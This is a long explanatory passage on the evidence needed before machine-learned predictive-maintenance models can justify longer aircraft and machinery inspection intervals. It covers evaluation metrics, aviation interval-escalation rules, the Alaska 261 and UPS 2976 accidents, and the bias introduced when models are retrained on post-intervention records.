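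The concordance index, or C-index, is the share of machine pairs in which the model assigned the higher risk to the machine that failed first. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The measure can use many censored records, because a machine still running at 20 months outlasted one that failed at 10. But it depends only on the order of the predictions, so if a model doubled all its predicted lives, its C-index would stay the same even though every interval based on them would double.

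The Brier score does test the probabilities. For a chosen time t, it is the average of

(outcome − predicted survival probability)²

where the outcome is 1 if the machine survived past t and 0 if it failed. The score is 0 for perfect predictions. It has little power to detect errors when failures are rare. If 1% of parts fail before t, a model that gives every part the correct 99% chance of survival scores 0.0099. A model that says every part will certainly survive scores 0.0100, although it would never call for an inspection. Testers often average the score over all times, and Giannoulidis and colleagues warn that very early and very late times, when the prediction is easy, can dominate that average. They therefore also report its worst value.

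An operator with a 1% risk limit needs to know whether about 1% of parts fail when the model predicts a 1% risk. This is calibration in the low-risk tail, and few datasets are large enough to check it. If 100 independent parts each have a predicted risk of 1% and a true risk of 3%, the tester will still see at most one failure about 19% of the time.

Many models don't give a probability that can be checked. In *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics* (2025), Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou find that a significant portion of the machine-learning publications they reviewed do not quantify uncertainty. They argue that accuracy alone is not enough for maintenance decisions.

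The prognostic horizon is how long before failure a model's predictions come within a set margin of the truth and stay there. If predictions for a gearbox become reliable only 30 days before failure, they can't justify a 90-day interval. Testers can calculate the horizon only for machines that failed, so it doesn't measure false alarms on healthy ones.

### Simulated jet engines

Researchers run many of these tests on C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), a NASA dataset from 2008. According to *CruiseBench* (2026), the simulator mimics wear in a large turbofan engine by changing the engine's flow and efficiency values. It records one snapshot of the sensors per engine cycle. The four parts, FD001 to FD004, have between 100 and 260 training engines each, according to *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025). FD001 and FD003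 have one operating condition, and the other two have six. The training records continue until the engine fails. *Degradation Modeling and Prognostic Analysis Under Unknown Failure Modes* (2024) describes how the test records stop at a random point before failure, and the model has to predict how many cycles remain.

The newer N-CMAPSS simulates complete flights, with climb, cruise and descent, from flight profiles recorded on real aircraft. It has far more readings per engine but far fewer engines. The subset in *Uncertainty-aware Remaining Useful Life predictor* (2021) has more than half a million training samples from six engines, and three more engines for testing. The training flights don't fully represent the conditions that the test engines meet, which makes the test harder in a useful way.

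These datasets let researchers compare methods on the same failures, which few operators could offer, but success on them is weak evidence for a longer inspection interval. *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (2026) criticises C-MAPSS for its unrealistic pattern of wear. It also notes that engines in N-CMAPSS wear out quickly without maintenance, whereas technicians wash, repair and adjust a real engine throughout its life. A 2025 challenge dataset adds simulated maintenance but has only a few examples.

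Researchers using C-MAPSS commonly cap the RUL at 125 cycles, so an engine with 300 cycles left has the same correct answer as one with 125. The cap is reasonable when early readings show no wear, but it means that neither training nor scoring requires the model to distinguish those two engines. Every engine in the dataset is also heading toward a known type of failure, so the tests can't show how often the model would raise an alert on an engine that stays healthy, or how it would respond to a new kind of fault.

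### Equally good models that disagree

Even on these tidy data, the choice of model can change the predicted risk considerably. In *Rashomon perspective for measuring uncertainty in the survival predictive maintenance models*, Yardimci and Cavus (2025) trained 19 survival models on each part of C-MAPSS. They kept the models whose C-index was within 0.05 of the best, which left between four and eight for each part, with average C-indices from 0.72 to 0.87.

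The remaining models' survival probabilities at 250 cycles differed by less than 5 percentage points on FD001 and by more than 15 on FD002, which has six operating conditions. Even the smaller gap would be too large for an operator with a 1% risk limit, because it could be several times the permitted risk. The published gaps describe each part of the dataset as a whole. The models may disagree more about a single engine, since differences in opposite directions can cancel out across a fleet.

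Part of the disagreement comes from how Yardimci and Cavus selected the models. They used the C-index, which tests only the ranking, not whether the probabilities are right. Selecting for calibration might have left models that agreed more closely. An operator who has several acceptable models can use the shortest of their intervals, but even that may be too long, because models trained on the same engines can share the same mistake.

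### How many failures a model needs

Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, try to calculate how many run-to-failure histories a model needs. Their main result limits the gap between a model's mean squared error on its training histories and its error across the whole fleet. With n histories, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

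B² × √[(2p ln(2en/p) + 2 ln(4/δ)) / n]

B is the cap on RUL, and p measures how flexible the model is. A whole history counts as one observation, however many readings it contains. This is the calculation's most useful lesson for an operator with millions of readings and a few failures.

Le and Nguyen's best-known estimate is that a typical recurrent neural network needs about 198 engines to reach a root mean squared error of 20 cycles on FD001. Their original formula is too loose to produce this estimate. With B = 125, p = 320, n = 200 and δ = 0.05, it limits the gap to about 31,000, but capped predictions can't produce a squared error above 125² = 15,625. Le and Nguyen therefore use a simplified version with an adjustable constant, which they set by assuming that 200 engines give an error of 20 cycles. The estimate of 198 just restates that assumption, with a small difference from rounding.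 In practice, a network trained on only 100 engines had an error of 16.2 cycles.

The comparison with other equipment is a better test because the constant was kept fixed. The predicted errors for jet engines, batteries and bearings were about two to eight times the observed errors, so the method tends to overestimate how much data is needed. For one bearing dataset, it gives a requirement of 143 histories, but only six exist. If the modeller builds in the correct law of wear, the requirement falls to about four, but a wrong law adds an error that more data won't remove.

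Censored histories can hold much less information about wear than complete ones. If wear grows with the cube of age, as Le and Nguyen assume for bearings, the first half of life holds only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of that information, so it takes 32 half-length histories to match one complete history. Le and Nguyen concede that their censoring formula works poorly for batteries. The formula measures how well the readings reveal the present condition, not how well they predict the date of failure.

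All these results concern average squared error. The main bound also assumes complete, independent histories from the same kind of fleet the model will be used on. An operator can't use the bound to find how many failures would confirm a 1% risk, because a model may predict the lives of typical parts well and still miss the few that fail early.

### Tests on real equipment

Recorded failures from working fleets are scarce. *A Large-Scale Annotated Multivariate Time Series Aviation Maintenance Dataset from the NGAFID* (2022) explains that this is partly because it would be unethical to ask pilots to fly faulty aircraft to collect data. Its dataset instead links flight recordings from a real fleet to the fleet's maintenance records, and includes both faulty and healthy aircraft.

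Recent tests on real machines rarely show the two things operators most want to know: how many failures the model would have missed and how many false alerts it would have raised. The earlier-described studies of six wind-turbine gearboxes and of Scania trucks tested their models only on machines that eventually failed, so their results can't be used to estimate the false-alert rate for healthy machines.

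*Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2026) takes its failure dates from the repair logs of two Nokia devices and splits the data by date. One device supplied 297,345 labelled hourly samples and the other 119,364, but a single failure can supply the label for thousands of samples. The results are mean absolute and mean squared errors, which don't show how many failures an inspection schedule based on the model would have caught.

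Vieira and colleagues do report false-alarm rates, though for laboratory bearings. They used the University of Ottawa's data, with separate bearings for training and testing. When they set the alarm threshold to detect 90% of faults, the false-alarm rate was 6.5% for faults in the inner ring, 7.6% for the outer ring, 9.1% for the balls and 46% for the cage that holds the balls apart. Even the lowest of these rates would be a burden in a mostly healthy fleet. If 10 of 1,000 bearings had an inner-ring fault, one round of checks would find nine of them and raise about 65 false alarms.

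## Evidence needed before an interval is lengthened

A model can do well on recorded failures and still not justify a longer interval. In the oil-debris example, technicians check the magnet every 100 hours, and the operator wants to extend this to 500. Technicians inspected every engine in the records on the 100-hour schedule. When they found too much debris, they removed the bearing, so nobody knows whether it would have lasted to hour 500. Even if the model flagged all of those bearings in time, the records can't show what happens when an engine it passes as healthy runs 500 hours without an inspection.

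Clean inspections carry some information. If technicians almost never find debris, few bearings are spalling, and only bearings that spall can fail that way. When defects occur, the risk depends on how fast they grow and how reliably the model detects them. The operator can measure that risk directly only on engines that have run the longer interval.

### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose the operator lets some engines run for 500 hours and none of them fails. If each interval carries a failure probability p and the intervals are independent, the chance of n intervals without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the risk is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

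(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur in n intervals, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of failure per interval is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. After 100 intervals without a failure, the true risk could still be as high as 3% per interval.

| Risk per interval to rule out | Failure-free intervals needed | Engine hours at 500 per interval |
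|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 29,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 149,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 15 million |

A fleet of 100 engines that each fly 3,000 hours a year completes 600 such intervals annually, so it would need five years to show a risk below 1 in 1,000. The engines are exposed to that risk during the trial, and if it were 1 in 1,000, the operator should expect about three failures. A single failure raises the number of intervals required to about 4,740. Even if the bearings were ten times safer than the target, about 26% of such trials would have at least one failure.

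The true risk may be far below 3/n, and an engineer may have good physical reasons to think so. The case for the longer interval then depends on those reasons, which the operator has to check separately. The intervals are also evidence only for the model and alert threshold in use at the time. If the operator later makes the alert less sensitive, the earlier intervals no longer show how safe the arrangement is.

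### Parts that share a weakness

The calculation is too optimistic when parts tend to fail for the same reason. *Impact of Early Life Failures in Services of Engineering Asset Fleets* lists bad batches of material, harsh environments and inadequate maintenance among the causes of large gaps between designed and observed lives. Each of these causes can affect many parts at once.

If all 2,995 intervals come from bearings made from ten batches of steel, the operator has plenty of evidence about those batches but a sample of only ten from which to judge future ones. If none of the ten was bad, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad batches is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. The next batch could be bad, and running the old bearings for longer would not show whether it is.

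Repeated intervals on the same engine are also not fully independent evidence. A common rough correction divides the number of intervals by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of intervals per engine and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 engines, 30 intervals each and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 intervals are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and the upper limit on the risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 260. The correlation is hard to estimate when nothing has failed.

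A shared model adds another link between the engines in a fleet, because if it can't recognise one kind of spalling, it will miss that kind on all of them.

### How aviation revises an interval

Aircraft manufacturers rarely have thousands of trials at a proposed interval, so they combine statistics with inspection findings and engineering judgement. The main procedure is Issue Paper 44, an appendix to the *International MRB/MTB Process Standard (IMPS)* (2022) of the International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB), a body of aviation regulators. It covers the Maintenance Review Board Report, which lists the initial minimum scheduled maintenance for an aircraft type, and was written for schedule changes made without machine learning.

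The manufacturer starts by collecting operators' maintenance records in a standard format. For each task, it needs to know how many times technicians did the work, including the times they found nothing, and the interval each operator used. It also needs each aircraft's serial number, age and use, and it must be able to trace every record to the original task.

Next, engineers match each finding to the task it concerns. For example, a technician who opens a panel to check a valve may notice corrosion on a nearby bracket. The corrosion isn't evidence about the valve, so it can't count for or against the interval of the valve check. A repair record linked to the wrong task also becomes a wrong training label for a learned model.

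The sample has to include older and newer aircraft and reflect the regions where the fleet operates. The IMRBPB does not require data from every region or from all extreme conditions, such as hot, sandy deserts. That makes data collection practical, but the new interval can then apply to desert aircraft even if none were sampled, and their parts may wear fastest.

The engineers then judge how serious the findings are and whether the new interval is short enough to catch a developing defect. For inspections that look for deterioration, the interval should be shorter than the shortest likely P-F interval. Where possible, the manufacturer also examines consecutive inspections of the same aircraft to see whether failures occur before the proposed interval would end.

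Some tasks produce few findings to analyse; a technician who greases a joint, for example, normally records only that the work is done. For such tasks IMRBPB relies mainly on an engineering assessment, which must consider slow damage such as corrosion from inadequate servicing. For parts that technicians restore or discard at a set age, engineers should examine workshop evidence of wear, corrosion and degraded lubricant.

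The outcome can be a longer interval, a shorter one, no change, a new task or the deletion of an old one. After a change, the manufacturer should gather more service experience before adjusting the interval again.

These rules can stop an escalation. According to MRO Management, a trade publication, the committee responsible for the Airbus A330's schedule wanted to extend the interval for one group of checks from 18 to 24 months and for another from 36 to 48 months. It missed those targets because it had too little data from aircraft inspected at sufficiently long intervals.

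Some intervals come from a safety calculation, such as those for checks that look for hidden failures in a backup system. The aircraft's certification assumes that technicians will find such a failure within a certain time. A longer interval gives the main system more time to fail while the backup is already dead. Having few findings is not enough to show that a longer interval is safe, because the combination is dangerous even when each failure is rare. CATA's *MRB task interval escalation* (2017), from a group of certification authorities, covers these tasks. Under Issue Paper 44, the manufacturer must review the earlier certification decisions and make sure the new interval does not invalidate them.

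### What 95% confidence covers

Issue Paper 44 calls for the manufacturer to justify a 95% confidence level separately for each task. Regulators may approve exceptions. The IMRBPB defines the confidence level as the likelihood that the whole fleet's performance lies within the range indicated by the sample.

Requiring 95% confidence does not by itself limit the failure risk. Fifty-nine failure-free intervals give 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%, and 2,995 give the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, so a manufacturer could truthfully claim 95% confidence in either case. A reviewer therefore has to ask which quantity the manufacturer estimated and what value would have been too high.

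A strict requirement for each task is hard to meet with a small fleet. If only 40 aircraft of a type are flying and the task is due every six years, the manufacturer would need 12 years to collect 80 results. Pooling tasks would give a larger sample, but a good record for door hinges can't make up for missing evidence about a flight control.

The FAA's guidance to airlines, *Reliability Program Methods* (AC 120-17B, 2018), is more flexible. It advises operators not to rely on one sample-size formula in every case, but to use a consistent, unbiased and repeatable method, with more data when the situation calls for them. This suits the variety of tasks on an aircraft but gives an outside reviewer less to check against.

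Helicopter fleets are often small and fly fewer hours, which makes a representative sample harder to obtain. This problem prompted Issue Paper 223, published as the IMRBPB's *Clarification of IP44 definition in IMPS* (2025), which took effect in July 2025. It describes how a manufacturer can make up for a smaller sample with better reports on each inspection, for example by investigating whether the damage is at the level the manufacturer expected.

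The manufacturer must still provide safety equivalent to that of the statistical approach, choose its sample conservatively and meet the requirements of Issue Paper 44. The IMRBPB gives no rule for how many ordinary results a detailed investigation can replace, so the claim of equivalence rests on judgement.

### Small steps, lead aircraft and teardowns

A small sample can provide more evidence when the parts are investigated in detail, because a measurement carries more information than a pass or a fail. In an invented example, ten bearings have all survived 500 hours. Based on survival alone, the 95% upper limit on the failure risk is 26%. A workshop then takes the bearings apart and finds wear between 0.25 and 0.35 mm, against a limit of 1 mm. If wear grows at a constant rate, all ten would reach 1,000 hours with no more than 0.7 mm.

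A teardown, the inspection of a dismantled part, gives an independent check on a learned model because engineers can compare the model's predicted wear with the wear they measure. They can also extrapolate the measured wear over a longer interval, but this assumes steady growth, and wear can speed up once a hardened surface breaks or the lubricant runs out. If the workshop takes apart only parts removed after complaints, it will learn little about parts the model passed as healthy, so some of those should be taken apart as well.

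Lengthening the interval in stages limits how many aircraft depend on the extrapolation. The operator might first move a few lead aircraft from 100 hours to 150, keeping the rest on the old interval. If inspections and teardowns show the expected wear, the rest of the fleet moves to 150 hours and the lead aircraft move to 200. Aircraft with many hours or hard operating conditions are good candidates for the lead group because they are likely to show problems first.

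A clean record at one inspection interval doesn't guarantee that a longer interval will be safe. Suppose debris is detectable for 250 hours before a bearing fails, and inspections always find it. At intervals of 100, 150 and 200 hours, technicians would catch every defect and record no bearing failures. At 300 hours, one defect in six would become detectable and cause a failure between inspections.

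The condition of the defects would give an earlier warning. With inspections every 100 hours, technicians would find a defect at most 100 hours after it became detectable. With inspections every 200 hours, they would find some defects only after 80% of the time to failure had passed. An operator who records the amount of debris could see this change before anything failed, but would miss it if they recorded only whether there was debris.

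Capping each increase offers limited protection if the total increase has no cap. Four successive increases of 20% roughly double an interval, and seven multiply it by about 3.6. Each increase therefore needs evidence gathered since the last one, as Issue Paper 44 requires.

### The FAA's standards for airlines

US airlines may adjust many of their own intervals under a reliability program, a set of written standards that the FAA has accepted. AC 120-17B, which describes how to build one, replaced guidance from 1978 in December 2018 and received an editorial update in July 2026. The revision followed a 2005 crash, after which investigators found contradictions in the FAA's maintenance guidance. FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee* (2013) announced the working group that reviewed the guidance.

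The programme needs numerical performance standards, such as the rate of component failures, pilot reports or delays. One common type has an alert level, and the airline investigates when the rate passes it. The FAA stresses that an alert level only identifies unusual changes and isn't a minimum level of airworthiness.

A system might average four reported defects a month, with an alert set at nine. If the reports follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, chance alone would set off the alert in about 2% of months. If a longer interval doubled the average to eight, the alert would go off in only about 41% of months. Monthly counts would be almost useless for detecting a change in the rate of a failure that normally occurs once in ten years.

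AC 120-17B also uses what the FAA calls the task yield, the percentage of the permitted interval that each aircraft used before the task was done. If a task is due every 7,500 flight hours and the airline does it at 7,100, the yield is 94.7%. The average yield in an analysis should be at least 90%, and no single yield should fall below 80%.

A clean result at 4,000 hours shows little about the condition at 7,500, so an airline can't use it as evidence for lengthening the interval. A defect found at 4,000 hours does count, because it may mean that even the present interval is too long. Yield measures performance only at the current interval, so an airline with a yield of 95% at 7,500 hours has no direct evidence about 10,000.

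The FAA recommends sampling at the proposed interval for several kinds of task, including lubrication, filter changes and checks for hidden failures. For lubrication, the airline can also use the amount of lubricant consumed or the wear seen in teardown reports. Ordinary reliability data are only secondary evidence for this task, because a joint can wear for a long time without causing a delay or a pilot report.

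Airlines can also fit a Weibull curve to failure times, and the FAA exempts this analysis from the yield limits when they apply it properly. But the fitted curve can extend well beyond the data, which is also a risk with a learned survival curve.

The FAA also warns against choosing only convenient evidence. An airline that uses a manufacturer's revised schedule to support longer intervals must also consider the revisions that add tasks or shorten intervals.

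### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. In its 2002 accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash to the screw mechanism that moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The threads of the screw's nut had worn away because the airline had not lubricated the assembly enough. No machine-learned model was used in the aircraft's maintenance.

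Two scheduled tasks protected the threads. Technicians greased the assembly, and at longer intervals they measured its end play, the looseness that shows how far the threads have worn. Alaska Airlines lengthened both intervals repeatedly, with the FAA's approval:

| Year | Lubrication | End play check |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 flight hours | 5,000 flight hours |
| 1988 | 1,000 flight hours | 26 months, about 6,400 flight hours |
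| 1996 | 8 months, about 2,550 flight hours | 30 months, about 9,550 flight hours |

The lubrication interval also passed through 1,200 and 1,600 hours between 1988 and 1996. Together, a series of smaller increases multiplied the interval by more than three and a half. The change to calendar months also removed the fixed limit on flight hours, so more intensive flying would add wear between visits without any change to the schedule.

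Each of the two escalations made the other more dangerous. When lubrication was due every 700 hours, one missed visit left the threads without fresh grease for 1,400 hours, compared with about 5,100 hours at the 1996 interval. With end play checks further apart, technicians also had fewer chances to find the resulting wear. The last check was in September 1997, and with a 30-month interval the next was not due until March 2000, two months after the crash.

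The NTSB named both extended intervals and the FAA's approval of them as contributing factors. It also criticised the lack of a fail-safe design to keep the loss of the threads from becoming catastrophic. It recommended that operators supply technical data and analysis for each task before changing an interval that could affect a critical component.

An airline-wide reliability record could not have shown whether the new lubrication interval was adequate, because poor lubrication caused no delays while the threads were wearing many times faster than expected. Teardowns or more frequent end play measurements on some of the aircraft could have tested the interval.

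### UPS Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, the left engine and its pylon, which attaches the engine to the wing, separated from a UPS MD-11 freighter during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew members and people on the ground. In its preliminary report that month, the NTSB described fatigue cracks in the lugs of the pylon's rear mount.

The aircraft had completed 21,043 flight cycles. Special detailed inspections were due at 29,200 cycles for the lugs and at 28,000 for the matching support on the wing, so the aircraft was about three quarters of the way to the earlier inspection. Technicians had last inspected the rear mount visually in October 2021, under a task with a 72-month interval.

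The preliminary report does not describe any lengthening of the intervals between these inspections, so this accident, unlike Alaska 261, concerns the evidence behind the original limit. Many aircraft may reach such a limit without trouble, but the estimate can still be wrong for one that cracks early or in an unexpected place.

Earlier failures in service had given some warning. In a January 2026 update, the NTSB reported that Boeing had written to MD-11 operators in 2011 about four failures of a bearing part in the same mount, on three aircraft. Boeing had judged at the time that such a failure would not create a safety-of-flight condition. Neither NTSB document assigns a probable cause, so the connection between the bearing failures, the cracks and the inspection limits remained unsettled at that stage. The earlier failures do show why engineers deciding whether to keep an interval have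 to consider how serious another failure could be, even when the number so far seems reassuringly low.

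## How maintenance decisions bias retraining

Operators retrain their models as new maintenance records come in. But once technicians start acting on a model's recommendations, the records no longer show what would have happened without those recommendations. When a technician replaces a bearing before it fails, the next model's training data doesn't include the failure that the replacement prevented.

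### From caught defects to a lower predicted risk

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 components, 100 would fail in the next period without intervention. The first model, trained on records from before anyone used its advice, correctly estimates the risk at 10%, and the operator schedules an inspection. Technicians find and replace 80 of the 100 components with developing defects, and the other 20 fail.

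The database now shows 20 failures. If the modeller counts the 80 removals as non-failures, the retrained model learns a risk of 20 / 1,000 = 2%. That is the right figure for a fleet that gets the inspection, but the operator wants to know whether the inspection can wait. The predicted 2% is below the 5% risk limit and seems to justify a longer interval, but without the inspection all 100 would fail, a risk of 10%.

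The model can also learn to underestimate a warning sign. Suppose those 100 components all vibrated strongly beforehand. Only 20 failed in the new records, so the model links strong vibration with a 20% risk of failure, although all 100 would have failed if left alone. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. If doctors take patients off a risky drug because a risk score flagged it, a new score fitted to the earlier prescriptions and the later outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger.

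*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. The paper notes that when modellers ignore this influence, it looks like an unwanted distribution shift, and they usually respond by retraining. In the example above, however, retraining introduces the error.

### What happens after several rounds

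Suppose two operators retrain their models after every period, using only the latest records and counting removals as non-failures. Both models fit their data perfectly. The first operator inspects only when the predicted risk is above 5%. The second adjusts its inspection effort to the predicted risk, catching 80% of defects when that risk is 10%, 40% when it is 5%, and so on.

| Period | First operator: predicted risk | Failures | Second operator: predicted risk | Failures |
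|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 10% | 20 |
| 2 | 2% | 100 | 2% | 84 |
| 3 | 10% | 20 | 8.4% | 33 |
| 4 | 2% | 100 | 3.3% | 74 |
| Long run | alternates | 20 or 100 | 5.6% | 56 |

The first operator has 100 failures after every good period. The second operator ends up with a model that predicts a 5.6% failure rate, which matches the observed rate. That model would pass a calibration test, but it allows almost three times as many failures as the first inspection did.

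Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns can occur. The predictions end up swinging between two values if, near the balance point, a rise of one percentage point in the predicted risk leads to enough extra maintenance to cut the failure rate by at least one point. They settle if the response is weak enough. The proof assumes a perfect fit in every round, so a better learning algorithm would not prevent either outcome. A more accurate method can perform worse in service than the one it replaces, which could lead an operator to reject it.

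Perdomo and colleagues are more optimistic about retraining. They give conditions under which it settles at a point where the predictions match the outcomes they bring about and the loss is close to the minimum. But a low loss means that the predictions are accurate, and the second operator's model also predicts accurately. Liley and colleagues show that a stable point doesn't generally minimize bad outcomes for the money spent on prevention.

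### Why ordinary survival analysis doesn't repair this

Entering the 80 removals as censored records still gives an estimate well below the true risk of 10%. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, the standard method for such data, updates the survival probability at each failure according to how many components were still in service. If technicians removed all 80 components before the first failure, 20 of the remaining 920 failed, which gives an estimated risk of 2.2%. If they removed them after the last failure, the estimate is 2.0%.

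The estimator assumes that the removed components would have failed at the same rate as those left in service. If technicians had picked 80 components at random, about 92 of the remaining 920 would have failed and the estimate would have been correct. Instead, they picked 80 that were about to fail. Statisticians call this informative censoring, because the removal carries information about when the component would have failed.

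Fixed replacement times avoid this bias. In *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026), the operator replaces every machine at a set time regardless of its condition, so the Kaplan-Meier estimator suits the resulting records.

Condition-based maintenance works the other way, since it aims to remove the worst parts first. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes failure and preventive maintenance as competing risks, so the analyst sees only whichever comes first. Analysts usually assume that the two times are independent. The paper describes that assumption as unreasonable here, because the maintenance crew probably knows something about the unit's state and uses it to prevent failure. Bedford and Cooke, in *Reliability databases in perspective*, likewise find the independence assumption "frequently unwarranted" for reliability data.

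Failure and removal dates alone can't determine the risk of failure. The risk could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the 80 removed components would have failed in the period, to 10%, if all of them would have. More records of the same kind would not narrow that range. *Deep Copula-Based Survival Analysis for Dependent Censoring with Identifiability Guarantees* (2023) cites a 1975 result that observational data can't show whether censoring is informative.

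Machine-learning papers on maintenance sometimes overlook this bias. Yardimci and Cavus write that survival models can handle censored data and so "are not affected by survival bias". Their test ended the simulated engines' records at 200, 225 and 250 cycles, so censoring did not depend on condition. The claim would be wrong for a fleet where technicians remove suspect engines. In *SurvCF(t)*, Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026) train on data that include Scania trucks, using the ordinary censored likelihood and no model of why a record ended. Their method then suggests changes in operation that would lengthen the predicted life, so any bias in the predictions would carry over into the suggestions.

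An analyst can get further only by adding an assumption. One option, known as random signs, is that the chance of catching a part before it fails doesn't depend on the age at which it would have failed. The failures that still occur are then a representative sample of all lifetimes, and if every history ends in either failure or preventive removal, the analyst can estimate lifetimes from the failures alone. Dropping the removals would be correct here, although it was a mistake for the three pumps removed at 20 months regardless of condition, because the right treatment depends on why technicians removed the parts. The assumption would be false if, for example, short-lived parts also deteriorate so fast that inspections rarely catch them.

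Another option is a copula, a formula that links the removal and failure times. According to the 2007 paper, the lifetime distribution can be recovered if the copula is known. In practice, someone has to specify how strong the link is. A cautious analyst would try several strengths and see how much the recommended interval changes.

### False alerts recorded as failures

The opposite error comes from counting every removal as a failure. Suppose false alerts also lead technicians to replace 90 of the 900 sound components. If the database has a single code for unscheduled removals and the modeller uses it as the failure label, the count is 80 + 90 + 20 = 190, a risk of 19%. The next model then schedules more inspections, which may lead technicians to remove more sound components and raise the estimate again.

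The labels also hide false alerts. Every flagged part gets a "failure" on its record, so every alert appears correct. This can greatly inflate the apparent failure rate when real faults are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 bearings, with ten real faults and about 65 false alarms, counting every flagged bearing and the one missed fault as failures would give a rate of about 7.5% instead of 1%.

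*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes self-defeating feedback loops, in which predictions make similar cases rarer, from self-fulfilling ones, in which predictions make them more common. Replacing bearings that show a suspicious vibration is an example of a self-defeating loop. Counting false alerts as failures resembles a self-fulfilling loop, though it adds failure labels without changing the number of worn bearings.

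### Recording what technicians found

Much of the bias comes from poor labels, which an operator can improve at modest cost. The operator should record whether each part failed, was removed with a confirmed defect, was removed and found sound, or is still in service. If the model's target is "failure or confirmed defect", the example has 20 + 80 = 100 events, and the estimate returns to 10%. Parts that were removed and found sound can be included as censored records, provided the false alerts were unrelated to how much longer those parts would have lasted.

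A component with a confirmed defect might not have failed within the period. If only 40 of the 80 defective components would have failed, the true failure risk was 6%, and a model trained on defects would overestimate it. That error at least favours a shorter interval. But the defect count also depends on the wear limit that technicians apply, so a workshop that lowers its limit will record more defects even though the parts haven't changed.

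Teardowns can confirm which defects were real, but if the workshop opens only the parts the model flagged, it gets new labels only for those parts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, calls this a model feedback loop and compares it to lending, where a bank learns about repayment only from the loans it approved.

Even a thorough teardown can't replace the missing readings from the end of a part's life. Their loss affects predictions of the failure date more than estimates of present wear, because Le and Nguyen also weight each reading by the square of its age when predicting failure. If wear grows with the cube of age, matching one complete history takes about 36 histories that stop at 60% of life (1 / 0.6⁷), or about two that stop at 90%. A cautious policy that removes parts early therefore gives the next model much less information about failure than one that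 removes them late.

### Censoring weights and causal estimates

Where the records show why technicians removed some components and left others, the analyst can weight the ones that stayed. Suppose again that the 100 components due to fail all vibrated strongly, that technicians removed 80 of them, and that the 20 left in place were a random sample. Each of the 20 represents five components and gets a weight of 5. The weighted number of failures is 20 × 5 = 100, and the risk is 10% again.

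Weighting works only if some suspect parts stay in service. If technicians removed all 100, there would be nothing left to weight. If they left only one, it would count as 100 components, and the estimate would be 10% if it failed and zero if it didn't. The weights would be wrong if technicians' choice of which parts to remove depended on something missing from the records, such as a noise they heard.

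Causal methods estimate how the same machine would have fared with a different amount of maintenance, and they face the same limits. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that operators tend to give more maintenance to failure-prone machines. A model that ignores this might estimate that maintenance does little good, since the machines that get the most maintenance still fail often.

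The team used more than 4,000 maintenance contracts from an industrial partner. One network generated plausible outcomes for the maintenance frequencies that each machine had not received, and a second learned from both the real and generated outcomes. This method's maintenance plans cost 7% more than the ideal ones. Plans from an ordinary neural network cost 11% more, and a single frequency for every machine cost 24% more. The ordinary network predicted well when the team assigned maintenance at random, but its errors grew as the assignment became more selective.

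Nobody can observe the same contract under every maintenance frequency, so Vanderschueren and colleagues simulated the numbers of failures and overhauls with a formula. The formula used only characteristics that were also available to the models, which rules out hidden causes in the simulation. The researchers acknowledge that no test can confirm the absence of hidden causes in practice, and suggest that people who know how past maintenance decisions were made should judge whether the data include everything relevant. Their method sets one frequency before a contract starts, and they leave sequences of maintenance decisions to later work.

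Analysts can also check against records from before the first model, which in the example still show a 10% risk. Liley and colleagues suggest using this earlier data alongside the new data. When the two disagree, the analyst has to work out whether maintenance prevented failures or the equipment changed, which usually requires more frequent measurements.

### Evidence from operating fleets

The argument that condition-based removals distort failure records is well established. Engineers were modelling the problem in the 1990s, and *The Design of Reliability Data-Bases* (Cooke, 1996) described maintenance that intercepts developing failures before they become critical. The further claim, that a retrained maintenance model lengthens intervals because its predecessor worked, rests on theory and constructed examples. Liley and colleagues' work comes from healthcare, and the one maintenance study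 with thousands of real contracts used simulated outcomes.

No known study follows an operating fleet through several rounds of retraining, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. It is probably small where most failures give no warning, because technicians prevent few of them. It should be largest where inspections work best, which is also where an operator would feel safest lengthening the interval.

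### Keeping a sample on the old interval

The most direct remedy is to keep some machines outside the model's influence. In the scheme that Liley and colleagues describe, the operator would not calculate predictions for a randomly chosen group, so predictions could not affect that group's maintenance. In the example, 100 components might stay on the old inspection interval while the other 900 move to the longer one. Technicians would expect to find about eight defects among the 100 and see about two failures. Ten events in 100 components give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%, enough to show that the model's 2% is too low.

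The operator has to choose at random which machines stay on the short interval. If it keeps the oldest machines there because they cause the most worry, the sample has the same bias as the rest of the records.

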